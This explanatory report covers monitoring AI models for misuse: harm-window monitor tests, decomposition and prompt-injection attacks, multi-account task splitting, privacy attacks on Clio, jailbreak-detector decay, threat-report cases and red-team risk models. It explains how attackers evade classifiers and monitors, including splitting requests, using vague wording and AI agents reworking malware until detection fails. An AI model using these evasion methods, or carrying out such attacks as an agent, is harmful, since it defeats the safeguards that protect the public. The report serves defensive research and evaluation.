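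In each harmful transcript, the harm window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. Flagging before the window opens interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong, and flagging after it closes is too late to prevent the harm.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. They also calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. These are the results for four monitors that ran on Google's open-weight model Gemma 4:

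| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Flagged at any time | Flagged in the window | Injection: AUC | Flagged at any time | Flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's action from its latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Judges the purpose of the tasks from the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | Exceeded the 10% limit | – |
| Judges the agent's action from the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
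| Extracts suspicious passages, then judges them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The second monitor was the best of the four at telling decomposition attacks from harmless work, but it performed close to chance on injection attacks. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on both, but the best of them flagged only half of the decomposition attacks within the harm window. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early.

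Another weakness appeared in the refusal twins, in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these twins on most of the models tested. In everyday use, these monitors would flag many users whose requests the model would have refused. Pramod and colleagues count this as a false alarm because the agent did no harm. A misuse investigator might disagree, since a person whose dangerous request is refused may try again elsewhere. A developer should therefore decide whether a flag is meant to stop an action or to identify a person, and set a separate threshold for each purpose.

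The scores are probably optimistic because one model wrote all the completions and simulated the tools, and the attackers did not adapt to the monitors. When Pramod and colleagues chose thresholds on separate data, the share of decomposition attacks that Gemma's monitors flagged in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The 10% limit on false alarms is also generous, since it would permit a million a day on Model M's traffic.

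### Harm in small pieces

One of the pipeline's blind spots is harm spread across several conversations. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology that well-guarded models usually refuse. Asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly. When a weaker model split each question into innocent-looking parts and combined the replies, the score rose to between 45% and 51%. A monitor that read each part separately would have had little to flag. Guessing may account for some of the correct answers, and answering a question is far from causing harm.

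A developer can keep a record of what each user has asked over time. *Magnet* (2026) argues that the main weakness is the lack of memory between sessions, and that monitors should track the capability a user has accumulated instead of inferring intent. It also warns that reducing a user's history to a single measure can fail because irrelevant material can obscure the signal. An account summary may fail in the same way if an attacker hides a few important requests among hundreds of ordinary ones.

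Account records do not help much if the attacker uses many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a standard monitor caught nearly all attempts at hacking exercises when the task was split within one conversation, but about 20% when it was spread over separate accounts.

Their own monitor compares each new request with clusters of earlier ones from all users. When enough moderately suspicious requests gather in a cluster, a language model reads them together. Comparing a request with 10,000 clusters takes far less work than comparing it with a million past conversations, so about 99% of requests were barely delayed. The monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one, but its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The tests had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, whereas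 Model M has a million, so its developer should not assume that the advantage would hold at that scale.

If the attacker uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the work, and none sees what the attacker does with an open-weight model on their own computer. No developer can solve this problem by improving its own monitor, although companies could compare what they find.

### Unretained data and genuine experts

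Some business customers have agreements under which the developer does not keep their data. Classifiers and probes can still examine these conversations as they happen, but later stages have little or no data to analyse. Tamkin and colleagues exclude trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio even in safety investigations. If a fifth of Model M's traffic came from such customers, clustering could cover at most 80% of it. Someone with a stolen login at a trusted company could then misuse the model with less risk of detection. To reduce this risk, the developer could check such customers more carefully before accepting them, or write an exception for flagged conversations into the contract.

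Experts cause the opposite problem, because their legitimate work looks like an attack. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending computer systems. Clio also found harmless programming questions about security among the classifiers' false alarms. If 2,000 genuine specialists used Model M each day and the monitor flagged half of them, this group alone would produce 1,000 false alarms, compared with nine true cases.

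The developer could verify specialists and apply looser thresholds to them. This would spare them many refusals, but a malicious insider would get the same freedom. Verified accounts therefore still need account-level monitoring, with thresholds suited to their normal work.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their finances and their employers' plans, so a critic can object that a company should not search millions of innocent conversations to find ten suspicious ones. The objection is stronger because misuse is so rare that most of the conversations flagged for human review are innocent. Even with two independent stages, Model M's reviewers would read 100 innocent conversations a day, or 36,500 a year. With the more realistic 590 false alarms a day, they would read more than 215,000 a year. A more accurate monitor protects privacy as well as saving money,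 because reviewers read fewer innocent conversations.

Analysts can often protect users' privacy by working from aggregated summaries instead of conversations. Clio, which produces such summaries, has four layers of protection. A model describes each conversation without private details, the software discards groups with too few users or conversations, the summarising model leaves private details out of its summaries of the remaining groups, and a final model removes any summary that still contains them. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries.

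This reply works better for research on general usage than for catching misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts, which they need to do to ban them. In these cases users rely mainly on Anthropic's limits on who can see the results.

Clio may leak private information even with all its protections in place. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and planted specially written conversations among real public chats and invented medical ones. When the attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, the published summary revealed the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker's confident conclusions were almost always right. The share of vulnerable conversations fell when the system analysed more of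 them. All the layers of protection relied on instructions or judgements that the planted text could influence, so they could fail together, as two similar classifiers can.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, as it opened the system to some external researchers, it reported that outside auditors had been unable to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider someone who knew a study's design and planted conversations to exploit it. They want a formal guarantee, such as a mathematical limit on how much one person's conversation can affect what is published. Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees difficult to apply to detailed written summaries. There is no evidence that anyone has carried out this attack on the real system,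 but the experiment is a good reason to restrict access to summaries. Anthropic already protects the summaries in its account-level monitoring as strictly as the original conversations.

Another reply is for the developer to delete conversations after a fixed period. This reduces what a thief, a curious employee or a government could obtain, but it also limits what the monitor can find. If a person spreads a project evenly over 60 days and the developer deletes records after 30, the monitor can never check more than half of it at once. The developer could delete the text sooner and keep only a short record of the dangerous capabilities each user has gained. That would suit the approach in *Magnet*, but the record would itself be sensitive, and a mistaken entry could count against an innocent biologist long after the evidence was deleted.

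### How a decaying monitor shows itself

Monitors get worse as people change how they use a model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training) and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own past judgements, without new human labels, reduced the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so a monitor could get worse faster if attackers study it.

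Retraining of this kind works when attacks change gradually. But if the detector mistakes an entirely new kind of attack for a harmless request, retraining teaches it to repeat the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate tool that checks whether a suspicious wording makes a model answer other questions it should refuse. The tool missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds that the detector had missed. Because it also raised more false alarms, they suggest using it to alert human analysts.

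The number of alarms is a poor measure of whether a monitor is getting worse at detecting misuse. Model M's first classifier raises about 10,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real. If it stopped detecting misuse altogether, the total would fall by less than 0.1%, much less than it normally varies from day to day. The number of confirmed cases is a better measure, but it could fall either because the monitor is failing or because fewer people are misusing the model.

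Cases discovered by other means can help separate these explanations. Suppose outsiders report 20 confirmed cases of misuse in one quarter, and the monitor had already flagged 15 of them. If it had flagged only 5 of the 20 cases reported in the next quarter, it has probably got worse, even if its own records show little misuse. Outsiders notice some kinds of misuse more than others, so the 25% is not a reliable estimate of overall detection, but a fall from 75% to 25% is unlikely to be chance. The developer could add this share to its register, with a trigger if it falls to half.

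Other signs can appear earlier. The share of traffic that the probe sends to the second stage may drift even though the product has not changed, or Clio may find more clusters where concern is high and flags are few. False alarms may jump when customers start sending much longer documents. A probe learns to read one model's internal activity and may misread its successor's, so the developer should test it again before a model update reaches customers, and retrain it if necessary.

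## Learning new misuse methods from investigated cases

When a reviewer confirms that someone has misused Model M, the developer can close the account and investigate how the person did it. It can then use the findings to look for others misusing the model in the same way and to update its tests. Much of the public evidence about real misuse comes from such investigations, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe in regular threat reports.

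### From a first signal to a new safeguard

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes six stages in its investigators' work. They detect suspicious activity, work out what the person was doing, attribute it to someone if the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they have learned. A May 2026 case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how this works.

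In one case, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a funding application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that might help to develop vaccines but might also make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated because the combination of the content and the institution was worrying. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so a developer that looked only at its block rate would have considered the case a success and not investigated further.

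The investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of the conversations. Its developers had also arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay network, and informed the authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform again through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The ban therefore achieved little by itself, but the continued investigation revealed that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

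Anthropic does not describe the safeguards that resulted from this case. It gave more detail about an earlier one, in which a criminal used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. Anthropic writes in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that it banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for such activity, added another detection method and gave partners technical indicators (traces such as network addresses that help others recognise the same attacker).

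The first sign of misuse can come from outsiders as well as from a developer's own classifiers. After a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenary organisation, Anthropic found an account that was producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. It used press reports and private exchanges with other investigators to find a large set of accounts belonging to North Korean workers, who were using Claude to hold jobs under false pretences. Model M's developer should therefore give outsiders a way to report misuse and assign someone to read the reports.

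Attribution is often the weakest stage of an investigation. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI inferred from language and vocabulary that one group of accounts supported the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but it could not tell which institution the operators worked for. A developer can ban an account without knowing who runs it, but it needs some idea of who is involved to judge how serious the case is. The skill on display has become a poor guide because AI now supplies much of it.

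### From assistant to orchestrator

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means secretly collecting a model's answers on a huge scale to train a rival. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical.

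The main change Anthropic describes is in cyber operations, where AI has gone from assisting attackers to orchestrating attacks. In most of these cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated parts of the attack rather than only answering the attacker's questions. People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen material and decided how to profit from it. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

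In one case, a group whose methods and targets matched those of Russian state espionage used AI at every stage of its operations, from researching targets to sorting stolen data. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. If the malware was detected, the agents altered it until it no longer was. People intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

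Defenders have long relied on discovery to set attackers back, because a group has to build new tools once everyone recognises its old ones. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", a capable group could now replace its tools faster than defenders can respond. A developer that counts on security software as an outside defence should check how quickly the software recognises altered tools, because such a defence, like DNA screening, can weaken while it is still in use.

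### Biological misuse by trained scientists

The funding application is one of five biological cases in the report. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind from its own platform. The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic withholds their names and countries because it does not claim they meant harm.

In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning and analysing experiments on avian influenza. Classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher sent thousands of messages, all to its weakest class of model. Anthropic estimates that the model's help was limited and mostly clerical. The case is good evidence that the classifiers on the stronger models worked. It also shows why a developer should keep monitoring its old and weak models, since people shut out of its best model may turn to them.

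The account in the third case turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete funding application for poxvirus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The case also shows a limit of monitoring by account, because a summary of this account's activity would have mixed the work of many people.

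The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. The classifiers let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain materials vague in progress reports. Anthropic banned these accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries.

Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably tell whether such technical work has a beneficial or harmful purpose, and that developers should offer advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not consider any of this evidence of an imminent threat. The cases show that trained scientists want this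 help and will evade controls to get it, but they don't show how much it helped, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude.

For Model M, these people's backgrounds matter most. Its developer ran a trial with novices, and its register calls for a study with trained biologists if such biologists appear in misuse cases. The developer should count cases at other companies, because the same people could easily open an account with Model M and may already have done so.

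### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Individual cases cannot show how common a method is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for broader patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only the banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample probably overrepresents long or careless operations relative to brief ones.

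They wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched the actions in it to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Some of the main shares were:

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack capabilities, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
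| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most accounts used AI to prepare an attack. Far fewer used it to move through a network they had already entered, but those accounts had higher risk scores on average. Guru and colleagues calculated the scores, which run from 0 to 100, by adding ratings for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. They added the ratings because multiplying would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The scores rate how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

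The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are doing riskier things with AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. There were about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half, and about 1.28 in the second. If the real mix of attackers did not change, Anthropic must have become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in six months, but it is possible, because Anthropic was already developing new detectors for the ransom case in August 2025, just before the second half began. Part of the rise is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

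### How one group's method reached others

Guru and colleagues gave the maximum score of 100 to a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a suspected state-sponsored group. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It had connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools so that the AI could carry out an attack, linking its stages and deciding what to do along the way.

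This group used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more, so a count of techniques would not have singled it out. The group stood out because of the scaffolding that joined the techniques together, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. An analyst who sorts each case into existing categories can record every detail of a new method and still miss what is new about it. An investigator should also write a plain account of how the operation worked before anyone sorts it into categories.

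By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, including spies, criminals and activists. That spring, one French-speaking activist used a framework of AI agents against 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets, and got inside at least 14. Some groups had built their own scaffolding, while others used similar software that was publicly available.

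The evidence that the method spread is stronger than the evidence of how it spread. Later groups may have copied the November campaign, downloaded the public software, or had the same idea as coding agents improved. The method may also be older than that campaign, because the criminal in the ransom case had let Claude Code make tactical decisions some months earlier.

Counting from November to April, about five months passed before one activist used a method associated with a state. If a developer tests once a year, on a date unrelated to such events, its next test has only a 42% chance of falling within five months. Model M's developer should therefore treat the publication of a new method as an event trigger, without waiting to see whether anyone copies it.

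### What OpenAI and Google found

OpenAI's reports put more emphasis on AI as one tool among many. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models for different parts of the work. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help only because the same user later had the model edit status reports.

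Several of OpenAI's cases also show how hard it is to measure harm from chatbot activity alone. Messages from one network of romance scammers suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these claims. In another case, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

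OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed on one platform without spreading, and higher categories mean wider reach. Activity aimed at American debates about AI and tariffs, which OpenAI reported in June, was in Category One. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an August investigation that began with AI-generated posts and uncovered a much larger operation, which still seems to have reached few people. Anthropic found that most of the material in its cases attracted little real interest, and that the widest audiences came through state media.

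Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a secondary account, reports that in October OpenAI placed a Russian operation in Latin America in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The operators ran a false research centre whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. An operation can therefore be serious even if the AI system gives it little uplift, so a developer should record severity and uplift separately.

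Google can also learn about misuse from its victims through Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations after a break-in. An investigator at a victim's office may find signs of AI whichever company's model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on both Mandiant and Google's own model, Gemini. In February, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software faster. By May, the group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use. Google has also announced the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this. But what investigators find after an attack is usually less certain evidence of how the attacker used AI than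 a record of their conversations with the model.

Google and Anthropic agree that attackers have moved from experimenting with AI to relying on it. OpenAI's more cautious assessment is consistent with this, because its February report mostly covers scams and influence operations. Those depend on reaching an audience to succeed, whereas AI agents can carry out more of a cyberattack themselves.

### Turning a case into a test

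A developer that responds to a case by recording a ban and a few network addresses protects itself only against the same person making the same mistakes. To learn more, it has to separate the method from the details of the incident and test whether its safeguards work against that method.

In the toxin case, the researcher had Claude keep the descriptions of materials vague. The toxins, the country, the state programme and the quarterly reports are specific to the incident. The method is that a trained scientist gets help with a dangerous project while leaving out the details that would reveal the danger. If nobody can describe the method in one sentence without naming the toxin or the country, the developer has not yet identified it.

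Model M's developer wants to know whether its account-level monitor would notice the method. To avoid producing dangerous material, it chooses a harmless subject, such as a type of baker's yeast, and instructs the monitor to treat research on it as forbidden. Writers then invent accounts, each with several weeks of conversations. In some, a scientist works on the yeast and uses the method described to hide it. Others have an innocent reason for being vague, such as a company chemist who leaves out a compound's name to protect a patent. Before the test, the developer decides what counts as success. For example, the monitor might have to flag at least 70% of the accounts that use the method, each before its project is finished, and no more than 10% of the others.

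To check that the test measures the method, the writers vary the method and the details of the incident separately. This gives four groups of 100 accounts, and two monitors might produce these results:

| Accounts | Flagged by monitor A | Flagged by monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Method, with the original details | 92% | 86% |
| Method, with a different country, field and type of document | 35% | 79% |
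| Original details, without the method | 60% | 7% |
| Neither | 1% | 2% |

If the developer had tested only close copies of the case, it would have chosen monitor A. But monitor A mostly detects scientists who write quarterly reports for a state programme, so it misses the same method in other settings and flags many innocent people. Monitor B detects the method itself, and passes. With 100 accounts in each group, the margins of error are at most about 10 percentage points, so monitor A's fall from 92% to 35% is too large to be due to chance.

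Some of the accounts should come from writers who have seen only the one-sentence description, because people who know the case tend to repeat its details without noticing. The developer can also try the monitor on a real case from another company that played no part in building the test. Since a monitor may respond differently to yeast than to a real hazard, specialists should test the monitor on a few more realistic examples under tight security.

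This test does not show whether Model M would actually help such a scientist. To find out, the developer could ask trained biologists to complete a harmless project with Model M, with some describing it fully and others leaving out the same kind of detail. If 60% succeed with full descriptions and only 35% with vague ones, an attacker who hides the purpose loses a good part of the help. If both groups do equally well, the method is more dangerous, and the developer has more reason to check who its users are.

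### The cases nobody publishes

Companies publish only the cases that they detect and choose to write about. They are least likely to detect the most skilful attackers, and their choice of cases depends on what they consider interesting, safe to reveal and useful to their reputation. OpenAI's June report included an operation that targeted OpenAI, and Anthropic's chapter on distillation accuses its competitors. The companies' stake in these cases does not make their claims false, but outsiders cannot see the records and have to rely on the companies' interpretation of them.

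Outside confirmation makes some of these cases more credible. Investigators studying the Wagner group independently identified the people behind the radio operation, and Microsoft published its own account of a technique the Russian espionage group used. The scientists' cases have no comparable public check because Anthropic withheld the details needed for one.

The number of published cases is a poor measure of the amount of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. A higher number next year could result from more misuse, more investigators or a decision to publish more.

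A developer can sometimes roughly estimate how many malicious groups it has missed by comparing two sources. Suppose Model M's monitor finds 40 malicious groups in a year, outsiders report 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The monitor found 8 of the outsiders' 20, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all groups, there were about 100 in total, and neither source found 48 of them. This estimate assumes that the two sources find groups independently. Careless groups are easier for everyone to find, so the true total is probably higher. Nobody can make such an estimate for the whole industry while companies publish only selected cases.

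### Incident databases and sharing between developers

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, collect reports of harm involving AI, largely from the news. They can cover open-weight models and companies that publish no threat reports, so they are useful for finding kinds of misuse that are missing from a register. Entries rarely identify the model version or describe the method in enough detail to build a test. The databases also contain few attempts that failed or went unnoticed. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents could fill some of these gaps.

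Model M's developer could have someone search the databases each quarter and check, for each relevant case, whether any row of the register would have caught it. The number of entries does not measure risk, because it rises with press coverage and does not include how many people used AI without harm.

Developers can learn more, and sooner, by sharing information with each other. When Anthropic investigated a network of dating apps that passed off AI personas as real people, it found that the operators used different companies' models for conversation, suggested replies and images. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and gave Apple and Google details on how the apps had evaded review in their stores.

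Suppose an attacker uses three companies' models, and each company has an independent 30% chance of noticing. Without sharing, each will act in 30% of such cases. If they share what they find, the chance that at least one notices and warns the others is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

When companies share warnings, they also spread their mistakes. If three companies each wrongly flag 1% of genuine biologists and act on each other's flags, almost 3% of biologists could lose access to all three models. A company that receives a warning should therefore investigate for itself before banning anyone.

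How long shared information stays useful also depends on what the companies share. Network addresses and account names allow a quick response, but they can soon go out of date. The operator of the virologists' platform had new identities within weeks. A description of the method stays useful longer and contains less personal information, but it would help an attacker more if it leaked. Developers therefore have reason to exchange the full description privately and publish only an outline.

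## Re-testing the safeguards after release

Model M's developer released it because it seemed too weak to be dangerous. New scaffolding and the free design tool have undermined that argument, so the safety of the release now depends on the safeguards. Outside testers attacked them for 300 hours without finding a general way past them. But safeguards can weaken even if nobody changes them, because release lets far more people look for weaknesses, and anyone who finds one can share it.

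The 300-hour test could miss weaknesses that the public would soon find after release. If skilled testers would find a weakness once every 100 hours on average, there is a 5% chance that they would miss it in 300. If 1,000 members of the public each spent five hours a month trying to get past the safeguards, they would spend about 167 hours a day in total and find that weakness within a day on average. A weakness that takes 3,000 hours to find on average would have had a 10% chance of turning up in the original test and an 81% chance in the first month after release. Members of the public far outnumber professional testers, but most are less skilled, so they would need more hours than this to find each weakness.

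The most serious weakness is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any dangerous question in a field about as well as it would without safeguards. An expert may need many hours to find one, but once someone posts it, others may need only minutes to use it.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A developer that knows how many hours its safeguards withstood still has to decide whether that is enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to do this. Their hypothetical developer has an assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer argues that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a limit it has chosen. It begins by measuring effort:

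1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and keep it from the staff who build the safeguards.
2. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the system and report what they find, tries to get those requests answered. The developer records each member's hours and grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).
3. The developer adds time for account bans. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, because banning the main red team would only slow the test down.
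4. The developer combines the results into a curve showing how long it takes to get past the safeguards for any number of requests.

An "uplift model" then converts effort into risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from each success (D), and f(t), the distribution of how long novices would persist. They also estimate the chance of success after t days of work, both without the assistant, p_none(t), and with an unprotected one, p_pre(t). The model assumes that safeguards only cause delay. If a novice can use Q answers a day, and getting past the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, the chance of success with the protected assistant, p_post, satisfies:

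p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, suppose a novice needs 100 answers to reach a 10% chance of success and can use five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days for the same 10% chance. The expected annual damage in each situation is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with p_post and again with p_none, and the difference is the damage that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the risk without the assistant contains p_pre instead, apparently by mistake.)

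In this model, safeguards reduce risk only if the delay makes people give up. If half of the novices in the example would persist for 20 days but only 5% would persist for 60, the delay reduces the share who persist and succeed from 5% to 0.5%. If 20% would persist for 60 days, that share falls only to 2%. The red team can measure the 40-day delay, but the developer has to rely on expert judgement to estimate how long novices would persist.

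### A simulated deployment and a one-month limit

Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that follows three policies. Before release, it tests the model and its safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. After release, it tests the safeguards continuously. Its red team can spend months on an attack, search the internet for new methods and buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. If the risk estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer corrects the deployment within one month by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

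In a simulation to check whether a one-month repair is fast enough, novices begin attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace the unprotected model allows. Risk rises gradually because each attempt still takes weeks or months. In the published example, risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month repair would have been in time.

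Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, and the three-month figure comes from example settings, not measurements. They describe their approach as a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. The one-month limit starts when the developer identifies the problem, so the two-month difference also has to cover detection. If a jailbreak circulates privately for more than two months before the developer identifies it, a repair that takes the full month comes too late even in the simulation.

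They also admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, though they believe a developer can make all of them conservative. The model assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt, but news of a working method could attract people who would not otherwise try. It also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant, although someone who keeps getting refusals might look for an easier route. The model covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it would not apply to the trained scientists in Anthropic's biological cases.

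The most important assumption is that causing harm takes at least two weeks and many requests. If a few answers were enough, an attacker could finish before the safeguards were repaired. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Their method therefore suits long projects, such as laboratory work, much better than cyberattacks that an agent could complete in an afternoon.

### What a faster repair is worth

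A simpler calculation shows how much repair time can matter. Suppose people make 20 serious attempts a month to misuse Model M. While the safeguards hold, 1% succeed, and once attackers know of a weakness, 20% do. Then:

extra successes = attempts per day × rise in success rate × days the weakness stays open

A repair that takes 30 days allows 20 × 19% = 3.8 extra successes, and one that takes 3 days allows about 0.4. If news of the weakness also doubled the number of attempts, the 30-day figure would rise to 7.8.

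The count of days starts when attackers first have the method, even if nobody reports it until later. If Model M's developer takes 27 days to notice the weakness and three to repair it, the result is still 3.8. If the developer notices in two days and takes ten to repair it, the result is only 1.5, so finding weaknesses earlier can help more than patching them faster.

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for help with biological and similar weapons would be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. With Model M's figures, a lapse in protection on 10% to 20% of days would raise the average success rate from 1% to between 2.9% and 4.8%.

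That calculation treats each attempt as a single event. Anthropic assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, a one-day lapse provides only part of the help and is tolerable. But the company admits it isn't certain, since someone might get a good plan in a short time and carry it out without the model. Short lapses would then be much less tolerable.

### Who looks for the weaknesses

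A developer can look for weaknesses in its safeguards itself, pay the public to look, or let a government institute do it. The developer then patches the weaknesses that turn up.

| Approach | Cost | Coverage | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing red team | Salaries and computing, even when it finds nothing | Thorough, but limited to one team's ideas | Can start the day a safeguard changes |
| Bug bounty | Mostly a payment for each weakness found | Many people with different ideas, but not those who would rather keep or sell a method | Unpredictable |
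| Outside institute | Mostly public money | Can compare companies, but tests only some models | Often tied to a release |
| Rapid patching | Engineers' time and more refusals of legitimate work | Only weaknesses that someone has found | Hours to days, or months for a basic flaw |

Software can do part of a red team's work. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of its GPT-5.6 models. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. OpenAI also said it would run automated attacks continuously after release. Developers can repeat an automated search after every update, but it may miss an approach that nobody built into it.

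Under a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week-long contest in February 2025 in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations with a protected model and four teams shared $55,000. Anthropic estimates that successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Its standing programme paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, so the top payment would be $520 an hour for 50 hours' work.

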